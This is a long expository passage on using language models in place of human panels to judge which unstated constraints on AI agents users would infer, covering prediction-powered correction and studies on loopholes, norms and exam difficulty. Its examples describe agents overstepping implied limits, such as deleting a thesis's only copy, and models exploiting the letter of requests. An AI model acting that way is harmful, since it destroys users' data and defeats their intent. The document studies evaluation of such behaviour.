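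Defenders of replacement can instead ask models to predict how people would answer. Chen and colleagues tested a similar approach by having models give a probability for each possible answer instead of picking one. They measured how far the results diverged from human answers, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of 1. On the US survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6's divergence fell from 0.082 to 0.017. For a yes-or-no question with a true share of 70%, that is like overstating the share by 13 points instead of about 24. This restores most of the disagreement among respondents that was lost when models picked one answer, but a 13-point error is still large when the judgment depends on whether the share passes a fixed threshold. The smallest model also failed to give usable probabilities for 85% of the international questions.

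### Whether claims about people need people

In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) objects in principle to replacing human respondents with language models and attributes the practice to six fallacies: equating text prediction with human intelligence, treating a model as the average human, treating a match between model and human answers as an explanation of human thought, ascribing a mind to the model, treating identities as fixed bundles of opinions, and using model data in place of human evidence.

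The fallacy of the average human applies directly to judging inferability, because developers train models to outperform people. Lin notes that GPT-4 already did better than people at recognising hints and indirect requests, which is close to the ability a panel is meant to measure. Matching answers can also mislead, because a model may have reached them differently. Cummins describes a study by Schröder and colleagues (2025) in which small wording changes altered the meaning of moral scenarios. People changed their ratings, but the models hardly changed theirs. A builder's scenarios often differ in just this way, as when a folder has a backup in one version but not in another.

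Lin describes a dilemma in using model data as evidence about people. Researchers can't assume that a model's answers match those of the group they are studying, so they have to check them against human data, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary. An old check may not be enough either, because a model's training text comes from a fixed period, and people's expectations about what an AI agent should leave alone could change quickly as more of them use one.

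A panel share is a fact about people, but it does not follow that only people can supply the evidence for it. An experienced survey researcher might estimate it well without asking anyone, and one would trust the estimate according to that researcher's record. Li Ning, one of Cui's co-authors, says in a Tsinghua University feature on their project that respondents don't necessarily need to have experienced the scenarios in such experiments, because the scenarios are made up. The same applies to a panel that reads about an imaginary folder. Still, people imagine the folder based on what has happened to their own, and someone who once lost a thesis will probably read the request differently from someone who has never lost a file.

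In the published version of *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, Lin accepts using models for role-play and for testing hypotheses quickly, if researchers validate the output against human data. Ashokkumar's co-author Hewitt holds a similar position, and in practice the two differ mainly over how closely the human data has to match the new use.

### When a rough yes or no is enough

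A builder who only wants to sort constraints into those people would infer and those they wouldn't can set aside much of this criticism. The model doesn't have to imitate individuals for this purpose. Simulated answers vary less than people's answers, but that does the most harm when the builder counts them instead of asking the model what share of people would infer the constraint.

The model's sensitivity to settings matters mainly near the threshold. Suppose its estimates are off by 15 points on average, as the rough calculation from Strimling and colleagues' data suggested, and the errors follow a normal distribution. A constraint that 40% of people recognise then has about a 5% chance of passing a 70% threshold, while one that 60% recognise has a 30% chance. A builder could accept the model's estimate when it is far from the threshold and send the other constraints to a human panel.

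A rule about borderline cases only works if the model is rarely far off, so Hullman and colleagues' argument still applies here. No such rule would have caught GPT-4.5's misjudgment of waving to a friend in one's own room. Scattered mistakes like this would let a few unfair items into a test. A systematic mistake, such as assuming that everybody checks for backups, would let in many related unfair items, all rated well clear of the borderline. Human ratings of a random sample of the builder's own constraints could reveal a systematic mistake, but a good record on surveys about politics or manners could not rule one out.

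## The case for correcting model answers with a small human sample

A random sample of human ratings shows how large a model's systematic mistake is, so a builder can correct for it. The model rates every constraint, people rate a random subset, and the builder compares the two average ratings on that subset. Human judgment remains the standard, and the model's answers only make the estimate of the average human rating more precise.

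Survey statisticians have long used a version of this method, called the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to predictions from any machine-learning system, and from averages to quantities such as medians and regression coefficients. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applied it to studies of people, treating human participants as the gold standard and a language model's predictions as extra observations that may or may not be informative.

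### How the correction works

Suppose a builder wants to know what share of a large set of constraints is inferable. Each constraint scores 1 if people judge it inferable and 0 if they don't, and the model's verdicts are scored the same way. The corrected estimate is:

human share on the subset + λ × (model share on all constraints − model share on the subset)

The bracketed term corrects for chance differences between the subset and the full set. If the subset happens to contain unusually obvious constraints, people will accept a larger share of them than they would of the full set. The model probably will too, which makes the term negative and lowers the estimate. Over many random subsets the term averages zero, so the estimate is right on average however poor the model is.

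λ sets how much the model's scores count. At 0 the builder uses only the human ratings, and at 1 makes the full adjustment, as in the original method. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) shows how to choose the value that gives the most precise estimate. To derive this value, let *Y* be the human score, *F* the model's score, *n* the number of constraints that people rate and *N* the number in the model's large set. The derivation is simplest if the *n* constraints are drawn at random from the same source as the *N*, but separately.

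1. Rearranged, the estimate is the average of *Y* − λ*F* over the *n* constraints, plus λ times the average of *F* over the *N*.
2. These two parts are independent, so the variance of the estimate is Var(*Y* − λ*F*)/*n* + λ²Var(*F*)/*N*.
3. The first term expands to [Var(*Y*) − 2λCov(*Y*, *F*) + λ²Var(*F*)]/*n*. Only the covariance can bring the variance down, so the model helps only if its verdicts tend to rise and fall with people's.
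4. The variance is lowest when λ = Cov(*Y*, *F*)/[(1 + *n*/*N*)Var(*F*)].

Adding the same amount to every model rating changes none of these terms, so a model that overstates every panel share by ten points is as useful as one that gets them all right.

### A worked example

A model rates 1,000 constraints and calls 82% of them inferable. On 100 more from the same source, the builder collects both human and model verdicts:

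| | People: inferable | People: not inferable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: inferable | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Model: not inferable | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

With λ at 1, the estimate is 68% + (82% − 80%) = 70%. The variance of *Y* is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176, so 100 human verdicts alone give an estimate with variance 0.00218. The variance of *Y* − *F* is 0.1856, so the corrected estimate has variance 0.00186 + 0.00015 = 0.00200, which makes it about as precise as an estimate from human verdicts alone on 109 constraints.

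Giving the model's ratings less weight makes the estimate more precise. The covariance is 0.64 − 0.68 × 0.80 = 0.096 and the variance of *F* is 0.16, so the best λ would be 0.6 if the model had rated an unlimited number of constraints. With 1,000 it is 0.55, which makes almost no difference. The estimate is then 69%, about as precise as one based on 132 human-rated constraints alone.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Equivalent human-rated constraints |
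|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 68% | ± 9.1 points | 100 |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 70% | ± 8.8 points | 109 |
| Corrected, λ = 0.6 | 69% | ± 8.0 points | 132 |
| Model only | 82% | ± 2.4 points | none |

If the 100 constraints are part of the 1,000 instead of an addition to them, the equivalents are about 115 and 131.

People accept 80% of the constraints that the model accepts and 20% of those it rejects, and the value 0.6 is the difference between these two rates. Applying the rates to the full set gives the same estimate of 69%, since 80% of 820 plus 20% of 180 is 692 of the 1,000 constraints.

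The model's own estimate has by far the narrowest interval and is the furthest from the human verdicts. Having the model rate more constraints would narrow the interval further without moving it closer to those verdicts. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, warns of this false precision in simulated samples and recommends using them to supplement human data rather than replace it.

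### What the correction assumes

The most important assumption is that people rate a random sample of the constraints. If a builder sends them the doubtful cases, or the first hundred that the team wrote by hand, the model's errors on those may differ greatly from its errors on the rest. Unequal sampling is safe only if the builder knows each constraint's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. If people in the example rated 50 constraints that the model accepted and 50 that it rejected, they would find about half of them inferable. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the full set brings the estimate back to 69%.

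The model's answers must also be independent of the human ratings. They aren't if a builder tries ten prompts and keeps the one that best matches the 100 human verdicts. If the builder chooses the prompt beforehand, the estimate is unbiased even when the prompt is bad, because a bad prompt only makes the estimate less precise. This removes much of the risk Cummins identified, that small changes in settings can reverse a result. For the same reason, the model could answer the prediction question while people answer the own-reading question, provided that its answers track theirs.

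The method treats the human verdicts as correct. If five people judge each constraint, the builder learns what share of constraints would pass with panels of five, which is not quite the share that would pass if the whole population voted. The estimate covers only the set the builder sampled from, as with Manning and Horton's method.

### How much human work a model can save

The model in the example agrees with people on 80% of constraints, but it can't replace most of the human ratings. Using it adds only as much as having people rate another 32 constraints, which would cost about $93 with five people per constraint and the pay and pace assumed earlier.

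The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the human and model verdicts. However many constraints the model rates, it can multiply the effective number of human ratings by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). In the example, ρ is 0.51, so the limit is 1.36. For each human rating to be as informative as five, ρ would have to be about 0.89. With the same 68% share and errors equally common in both directions, the model would have to agree with people about 95% of the time to reach that correlation.

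Agreement is a poor guide to the gain because a model can often agree with people even when its answers carry no information about theirs. Suppose people find 89% of constraints inferable and a model accepts a random 89%. It will agree with people 80% of the time and have the right average, but its correlation with them will be zero. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that such cases exist at every level of agreement from 50% to just below 100%.

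Their main result concerns a model that judges another model's answers. They assume that the builder draws the true labels at random, that both the labels and the judge's marks are yes or no, and that the estimate must be unbiased. If the judge's marks match the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, then no correction method can give a more precise estimate than twice as many true labels would give without the judge. This means that using the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision.

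The same mathematics applies to inferability, with the share of inferable constraints in place of the evaluated model's score. A rater that accepted every constraint would agree with people on exactly that share, so the limit of two applies whenever the model agrees with people no more often than that. Suppose people accept 85 of 100 constraints and the model agrees with them on 80. Even if the model correctly rejects all 15 that people reject, it must also reject 20 that they accept, so most of its rejections are mistakes. The ceiling is then about 1.5. The model in the worked example agrees with people more often than a rater that accepts everything (80% against 68%), so the limit of two does not apply to it, but its own ceiling is still below two.

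Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible saving in human labels on a test of multiple-choice questions and on one where experts compared chatbot answers. The saving stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes or no helped, and pushed the factor slightly above two in one more case. A builder should therefore ask the model to estimate the share of the panel that would say yes, because this gives more information than a verdict. Larger savings are also possible if judging is much easier than doing the task. The judges in these experiments are now old, and a newer model may well match people more closely, but to increase the saving it would have to raise its correlation with human answers, not just its agreement rate.

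Studies that combine human and simulated respondents have gained even less. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, the combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. Another team gained up to 14% with 100 human answers to large social surveys. One reason is that individual answers are hard to predict, since people often answer the same question differently on another day. A panel's verdict varies less, so predictions about constraints might do better. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher who has enough human data to estimate the model's bias still needs the model.

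### Correcting the share for a single constraint

A builder can also apply the method to one constraint at a time, treating people as the items, which is closer to the mixed-subjects design. For the backup constraint, the builder would ask a sample of home users the own-reading question, then have the model predict the answers of those users and thousands more from their backgrounds. This gives a corrected panel share for that constraint.

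For this correction, it matters whether the model can predict which individuals would think of backups. A builder who needs only averages could otherwise ignore that ability. Suchecki and Florès found a correlation of 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at which the model would add less than 9% to the value of each human answer. Their figure is for social and political attitudes, though, and may not carry over to file deletion.

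With a small panel, adding the model's answers might not help. *PPI++* promises intervals that "always improve" on those from human data alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, point out that the guarantee holds only as the human sample becomes large. With few ratings, the builder's estimate of the best λ is unreliable. For normally distributed data, the correlation must exceed 1/√(*n* − 2) before the model improves the estimate, and a similar rule holds for yes-or-no answers. With 100 ratings the minimum is 0.10, and the correlation in the worked example is well above that. With ten it is 0.35, and a model with a correlation of 0.28 would make the estimate worse on any panel of fewer than 15 people.

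By Mani and colleagues' formula, adding a model whose answers are pure noise does only as much harm as losing one human rating. A more serious problem is that using the same ratings to choose λ and to calculate the interval can make the interval too narrow. The builder can avoid this by choosing λ on one half of the ratings and estimating with the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) derive estimators for experiments that remain unbiased even in small samples, and a way to divide a budget between people and predictions.

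### A valid average and valid decisions

In the worked example, the builder knows that about 69% of the constraints are inferable, but the correction does not change any individual verdict. The model still accepts 820 of the 1,000 constraints. If the error rates from the overlap hold, people would reject about 164 of those and accept about 36 of the 180 that the model rejects. These two kinds of mistake partly cancel in the average, and the correction removes the remaining error there. A test that enforced all 820 constraints would still be unfair on about one in five of them.

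The average is enough for some purposes. To report how often an agent breaks inferable constraints, a builder can use the same method to estimate the share of constraints that are inferable and the share that are both inferable and broken, then divide the second by the first. The score can then be approximately right even if nobody knows exactly which constraints were inferable. But a developer who trains an agent on its failures needs to know whether each failure was real. Averages for parts of the test also need their own human ratings, because errors in the model's ratings that cancel out over the whole test may not cancel out within a part.

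Two papers extend the correction from one average to many. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) estimates many averages in parallel, and *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) addresses cases with only a handful of human labels for each average. A builder could treat every constraint as a separate average, but having five people judge each of 1,000 constraints would take 5,000 judgments and cost about $2,900, on the same assumptions as before.

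If people rate only the random sample of 100, the model's verdict is the only evidence about each of the other constraints. The builder can say that a constraint the model accepts has about an 80% chance of being inferable. If the backup constraint is one of the 820, the builder would give it the same 80% chance, even if only 40 in 100 home users would have thought of it.

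## How well models predict human judgments about implied limits

A small human sample can correct a model's average, but the model adds little unless its answers correlate with people's. They do for everyday manners in the United States. Implied limits may be harder to predict, because a rater has to work out what a request leaves unsaid. No published study appears to compare a model's predictions with a human panel's answers about the constraints on an AI agent. The closest evidence concerns people who follow the literal wording of a request but defeat its purpose. Larger studies test how models interpret legal rules, judge what is reasonable and rate everyday behaviour, but these tasks are less similar to inferring an agent's unstated constraints.

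### Following the letter of a request

A mother tells her daughter Kailani, "Don't call your brother," and Kailani texts him instead. Psychologists call this a loophole, an action that fits the words of a request but not its intended meaning. An agent that frees disk space by deleting the only copy of a thesis does something similar, but unlike Kailani, it may not know what the request meant.

In *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, Murthy, Parece and colleagues (2023) compared eight early language models with 180 US adults on 36 scenarios in which somebody obeyed a request, refused it or used a loophole. The raters judged how much trouble would follow, how upset the other person would be and how funny that person would find it. People expected loopholes to cause much more trouble than obedience but less than open refusal, and they found loopholes a little funny.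 GPT-3.5 came closest to these ratings. Most of the other models predicted trouble even for people who obeyed, and none reliably rated loopholes as funnier than refusals.

Those models are now only of historical interest, but the study also has a limitation that a better model would not fix. Its raters judged actions after reading what somebody had done, so their judgments don't show whether they would have inferred the limits from the request alone. A home user who would be furious to lose the only copy of a file might still not have thought of backups when reading the request.

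Later models are good at identifying what a speaker means, at least in simple cases. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a stock of objects, such as gold rings, and told them to keep as many as possible while complying with the user. The user asked for "some". In a separate multiple-choice question about whether the user wanted one object or more than one, 11 of 14 models chose "more than one" every time. Yet Llama-3.1-70B, one of the 11, gave the user a single object in 318 of 480 trials. So when an agent breaks a limit, a builder can't conclude from this that the limit was hard to infer.

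The models did worse on a question about whether the government would prefer a taxpayer to pay more or less tax. The researchers expected "more". GPT-4o gave that answer 39% of the time and Qwen-2.5-72B only 4%, although a smaller Qwen model gave it 73% of the time. The models' explanations often included the argument that high rates encourage tax avoidance or slow the economy, which economists do make but most people probably wouldn't think of first. Choi and colleagues did not ask any people, so the "right" answers in both tests are the researchers' own. If most people would also say "more", then some large models missed the obvious reading because of their reasoning, and a model rater could misread a request to an agent in the same way.

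### Reading a rule as ordinary people would

Courts often have to decide how an ordinary person would understand a word, and a few US judges have consulted a chatbot for help. The University of Melbourne's *Chatbot of the Common People* describes two of them. In 2024, Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In 2025, Joshua Deahl used it in a case about a dog left in a hot car, where the court had to decide whether the danger was common knowledge. ChatGPT answered that leaving a dog in those conditions was very harmful, and Deahl took the firmness of the answer as a sign that everybody knows the danger.

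Deahl may well have been right about the danger, but ChatGPT's answer is weak evidence of what other people know, because Deahl asked it for a fact rather than a prediction about people. ChatGPT would presumably answer just as firmly that keeping the only copy of a file on an old laptop is risky, even if most laptop owners never think about it.

Researchers who have compared models with people on questions like Newsom's have found a poor match. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with those people had given to similar questions of legal interpretation. The two were "at best moderately correlated", which the researchers consider too weak for courts to rely on. A correlation that weak would also spare a test builder few human ratings. If "moderately" means about 0.5, then by the formula for corrected estimates, adding the model helps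 at most as much as collecting a third more human ratings.

Models can also give inconsistent answers to the same legal question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), three models did so on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of 500 questions. This inconsistency could be useful if it occurred on the questions that divide people, but most of it came from the individual model rather than the question. Only 24 questions produced inconsistent answers from all three models, compared with 11.5 expected by chance. A builder can average out this kind of noise by asking repeatedly, but that won't correct a consistent answer that most people would disagree with.

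Legal interpretation starts from a written text, but when a constraint is unstated, the rater must work out what the limit is as well as apply it. There is little reason to expect models to match people better on this task than on legal interpretation.

### Judging what is reasonable

The most encouraging results come from *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025), which repeated three studies of how lay people judge negligence, consent and contract terms. The replications used nearly 10,000 simulated decisions from up to eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the negligence and consent studies, lay people's judgments had differed from textbook law, so a model that merely repeated textbook law would have produced the wrong pattern.

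Arbel treated each session with a model as a separate experimental subject. A model reached through a programming interface starts every session with no memory of the others, so Arbel could randomly assign sessions to different versions of a scenario. Each session contains only one version, so the model can't exaggerate the contrast between versions to suit the researcher. In one condition, each session also began with a description of an invented person, such as a married 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner who leans Democrat.

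For negligence and consent, a replication counted as successful if the models' ratings moved in the same direction as people's from one version to the other. This criterion doesn't require deciding whether a model's 6 out of 10 means the same as a person's. But a builder who applies a fixed threshold to the ratings has to decide this, so the sizes of the effects matter too.

The negligence study, originally by Christopher Jaeger, describes accidents that somebody could have prevented. Participants learned that either 90% or 10% of people take the precaution, and that it was either cheap or expensive relative to the harm it prevents. They blamed people far more for skipping a common precaution than a rare one. The effect of cost was small enough to be due to chance, although cost is central to economic accounts of negligence. In this replication, common practice also affected the judgments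 of six of the seven models more than cost did, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the exception.

In Roseanna Sommers's consent study, a customer buys something mainly to earn reward points and plans to give the product away. The clerk lies either about what the product is or about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, but also that the customer had consented more in that case. On each question, seven of eight models matched the direction of the human judgments.

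| Change in the scenario | Rating | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution common instead of rare | Negligence (21-point scale) | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| Precaution cheap instead of expensive | Negligence (21-point scale) | +1.11 | +4.41 |
| Lie about points instead of product | How much the lie matters (1–7) | +0.85 | +1.40 |
| Lie about points instead of product | Consent (1–7) | +1.04 | +0.35 |

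The third study, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, concerns a $2.99 fee in the fine print of a contract that a salesperson had described as free of fees. The study used only one version of the scenario, so Arbel compared the models' average ratings with those of lay people and of people with legal training. All eight models rated the fee as more enforceable than consented to, and more consented to than fair. Both groups of people gave the same order, so it can't show which group the models resemble. The average ratings of five of the eight models were closer to those of lay people, a split that chance could easily produce.

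Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters. In the table, the models doubled the effect of common practice, quadrupled the effect of cost and cut the effect on consent to a third. Common practice counted about 4.5 times as much as cost for people but only 2.2 times as much for the models. A builder therefore could not rely on halving every predicted effect, the correction that GPT-4's errors on survey experiments might suggest.

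The absolute ratings of consent are more worrying than the changes. When the lie was about points, people rated the customer's consent at an average of 4.72 out of 7, above the midpoint, while the models rated it at 2.42. An unstated constraint is a limit on what a user has consented to, so a model rater with the same tendency would see limits where users see none and certify too many constraints. Pochampally's comparison found a similar difference, since the students often let the agent go beyond its instruction and the models almost never did. Arbel speculates that developers' later training has made the models cautious about consent.

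In the negligence study, describing an invented person to the model reduced the average error for cost from 5.64 points to 3.30 but raised the error for common practice from 3.52 to 4.72. Mistral Medium came closest to human judgments on negligence and Grok-4-Fast on consent, so a builder could not pick one model as the most human-like for both.

Arbel thinks the case for such simulations is strongest when a legal question depends on what ordinary people actually think, and would leave judgments about what they ought to think to human decision-makers. The share of a panel that infers a limit is a fact about what people actually think. But these scenarios state every relevant fact, including the clerk's lie and the share of people who take the precaution, so the raters had only to weigh them. Someone reading "Delete old documents" has to think of backups unprompted.

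Many limits on agents are also matters of degree, such as how old a document must be before an assistant may delete it. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco at Duke University studied this kind of judgment using 25 quantities, such as the notice a landlord should give before entering a flat and the length of a traffic stop. About half of their 500 participants gave amounts they considered reasonable, and the rest gave amounts they considered ideal. Each of 26 models answered every question 20 times.

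The researchers conclude that models track people fairly well and that no average is "wildly divergent", which is generous given the gaps on some questions. The median person thought the government could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median model answer was 90. The models' answers were also higher for a reasonable wait for a criminal trial (12 weeks, against 6 for people) and lower for the share of profits that a carmaker should spend on extra safety features (5%, against 15%). They were close to people's answers on the reasonable length of a traffic stop (15 minutes, against 12) and statistically indistinguishable from them on delays to building work.

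These errors mostly favoured governments and companies, so models are not stricter than people about everything. However, their answers vary less than people's. Nearly every model answer gave the landlord's notice as 24 hours, while people disagreed with one another. The distributions of human and model answers differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions.

As with silicon samples, such uniformity can distort a panel share. If a model always answers "five years", its answers would imply that everyone objects to deleting a four-year-old document, even if half of home users would allow it. Patel and colleagues asked about institutions and legal duties, not computer files, and told participants to imagine a legal setting. People thinking about their own folders might answer less carefully, and their answers would probably vary even more.

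### Norms in other countries

All these human ratings come from the United States or from American legal questions. An agent's users may live anywhere and may disagree about what it should leave alone. For example, an assistant that messages a user's manager at the weekend to chase a reply might mortify some users and not bother others.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares model estimates with ratings from 25,422 people in 90 societies, who had judged how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours were in 10 situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating in each society. For a typical scenario, the models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the human averages did.

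The models also had trouble telling which societies were more permissive. Across societies, their estimates correlated with the human averages at only 0.23 to 0.33. They did best on kissing and flirting, and poorly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. If so, models will probably also struggle to predict how societies differ on agent constraints, because few people write about their country's attitudes to actions such as an assistant tidying a shared folder.

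Both this study and the earlier one on American norms tested GPT-5, so its results can be roughly compared. Its average error was 9% of the width of the rating scale in the American study and 17% in this one, though the behaviours, samples and scales differed. On average, all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on a scale five points wide.

For a builder, the danger is a constraint that people infer in one country but not in another. Suppose 65% of the panel infers the constraint in one country and 91% in the other. A model that gets the overall average right but halves the difference would predict about 72% and 85%. With a threshold of 70%, the constraint would pass in both countries when it should fail in the first.

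Better prompts helped only a little. Prompting in the local language made the models' estimates vary more between societies, but for two of the four models the extra variation did not match the real differences any better. Participants in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the difference between their answers in either English or Arabic. When the prompt named no country, the models gave answers much like their own estimates for the United States. Those answers did not match the real American ratings especially well, so a builder who leaves out the country may not get an accurate picture even of American users.

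About 70% of the participants were students, so the ratings don't represent whole populations. The student sample probably doesn't explain the errors, because asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely improved its estimates of their ratings. A larger uncertainty is whether limits on agents vary between countries as much as manners do. Losing the only copy of something is bad anywhere, but expectations about privacy and rank may differ a lot.

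### What people would do and what they should do

People's habits can differ from what they expect of others. Many people accept software licences without reading them. A model that has learned this from text might predict that few users would mind if an assistant accepted a licence for them, even though many would say the assistant should have asked first. An implied limit depends on what users think the assistant ought to do, so a model that relies only on what people usually do could miss it.

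In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) found that models were worse at predicting people's judgments of how others should react to a broken social norm than of how others would react. They showed 871 people scenarios from a set of 450, each involving a norm violation, and asked both questions. The possible reactions included doing nothing, gossiping and confronting the person. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, took the same survey. The researchers scored how well each model's answers separated cases where people expected some form of punishment from cases where they did not.

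The score, called F1, penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. For reactions by family and close friends, the models averaged 0.69 on what people would do and 0.62 on what they should do. For acquaintances, the averages were 0.56 and 0.46. Elsewhere the paper gives higher scores for what people would do (about 0.8 and 0.7), so the size of the gap is uncertain, but in both sets of figures the models scored lower on what people should do.

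The models again erred towards strictness. People expected strangers to do nothing 60% of the time and generally favoured restraint. The models predicted too much gossip and confrontation, and when the question changed from "would" to "should", their answers shifted from gossip towards confrontation. Rai and colleagues suggest this is because internet text contains more outrage than everyday tolerance, and because later training may reward firm moral answers.

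A builder can avoid part of this problem by asking the model to predict people's judgments rather than give its own. The models in this study filled in the survey themselves, so their "should" answers resemble replies to a verdict question. A prediction question would ask what share of people think the assistant should have spared the files. The American study of manners asked for predictions of this kind and got accurate averages. But the cross-cultural study tried both kinds of question, and the models understated the differences between societies either way.

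The survey also covers how people react to a broken norm, which is harder to judge than whether the act was wrong. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gave wrongness ratings similar to people's, while Claude Opus 4.5 rated the acts as less wrong. A model could therefore misjudge how people would punish a breach but still correctly predict that people would see one. For example, someone who says nothing when a colleague deletes a shared file may still think the colleague should have asked.

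## Whether models can tell what people would overlook

Most of the human ratings discussed so far record opinions, such as how rude it is to belch in church. Inferability also depends on what people overlook, such as the backups that many home users wouldn't think of. Anyone who has already thought of the backups will find it hard to predict that others would overlook them, because people who know something overrate how obvious it is to others. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge, and it is closely related to hindsight bias.

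The curse of knowledge can affect the builder who wrote the constraint and anyone who reads it in a verdict or prediction question. It is less clear whether it affects language models. In a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 made almost no mistakes about what characters in a test believed, and showed no curse of knowledge. The researchers point out that a model that predicts perfect reasoning may be wrong about people who reason imperfectly. In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to spot story characters who act on information they couldn't have. Most leading models did little better than chance and far worse than people.

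### Simulated people who know too much

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had OpenAI's models answer ten general-knowledge questions as various named people. With ChatGPT and GPT-4, most of these simulated people gave exactly the right answer, even for the melting point of aluminium. Aher and colleagues called this the "hyper-accuracy distortion". Because earlier models didn't show it, they suspected it was caused by the later training that makes models more truthful. When they asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how far away the moon is, the child in the story divided the distance by the speed of a car and got 3,982 hours.

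Models also expect people to make better decisions than they do. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $7. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. The results were similar when the models predicted what share of people would choose each gamble.

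In a second experiment, models inferred people's preferences from their choices, and these inferences closely matched those of human participants. People also assume that others are more rational than they really are, so the prediction question is risky even with a human panel. A model and a panel could agree that 90% of home users would think of backups, and both be wrong about what home users write when asked the own-reading question.

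The pattern continued in later models and other tasks. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), simulated participants in business experiments came closer than real ones to the most profitable orders and the best forecasts. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximise expected gains by default when they make their own choices, though this does not show how they would predict people's choices.

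### Predicting which exam questions people get wrong

Exams offer the best large-scale test of whether models can predict human failures, because examiners record how many people answer each question correctly. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models about 4,200 exam questions with the correct answers and asked them to estimate how hard each question was for students. The questions came from the SAT (a US college admission test), a US medical licensing exam and a Cambridge English reading test.

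The average rank correlation between the models' estimates and the real difficulty was 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relation. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, ahead of the newer GPT-5 at 0.34. The advanced models' estimates clustered at the easy end of the scale, which overstated the students' ability. These estimates were also closer to one another than to the students' results.

A verdict or prediction question also shows the rater the answer, so builders who use one may get the same overestimate. But the study never had models estimate difficulty without the answer, so it can't show that seeing the answer caused the overestimate. The models' own ability may matter as much. Of the medical exam questions in the hardest third for students, 70% were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models. Telling a model to answer as a weak student typically changed its accuracy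 by less than one percentage point.

Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, tested two ways of using language models to predict how well US school students would do on 631 maths questions from a national assessment. They first asked ten open models what percentage of students would answer each question correctly. The predictions had almost no correlation with the real percentages (between −0.14 and 0.14), and GPT-4o did little better. They then had each model answer as a class of 300 students at four levels of skill, and counted the correct answers. The correlations for individual models rose to between 0.40 and 0.78.

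For survey answers, asking a model for a prediction looked safer than having it simulate people one at a time. Simulation did much better on exam questions, perhaps because the prompt made some of the simulated students weak. The size of the gap may depend on the test and the wording. GPT-4o's rank correlation on SAT maths was 0.55 in the study by Li, Chen and colleagues, but at most 0.15 when Acquaye and colleagues asked it for percentages.

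Models that were worse at maths often simulated students better. Gemma 3 27B answered 83% of the questions correctly when it wasn't playing a student, and its simulated classes reached correlations of at least 0.70 in every grade. Llama 3.3 70B answered 92% correctly but simulated students relatively poorly. The most capable model may therefore be the wrong choice of rater. Even the better simulations were poor at predicting students' mistakes. The most popular wrong answer was the same for real and simulated students on only 31% to 47% of questions, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing.

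### Prompts that describe what people don't know

A high correlation means that a model ranks the questions well, but applying a threshold also requires its estimates to be at the right level. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, measured both ranking and level on 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered. They gave each simulated student a profile stating which of five skills the student had mastered. For example, a student might be able to subtract simple fractions but not borrow from a whole number.

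The table gives the average error in the predicted share of students who answer correctly, for two models with reasoning switched on.

| Information in the prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
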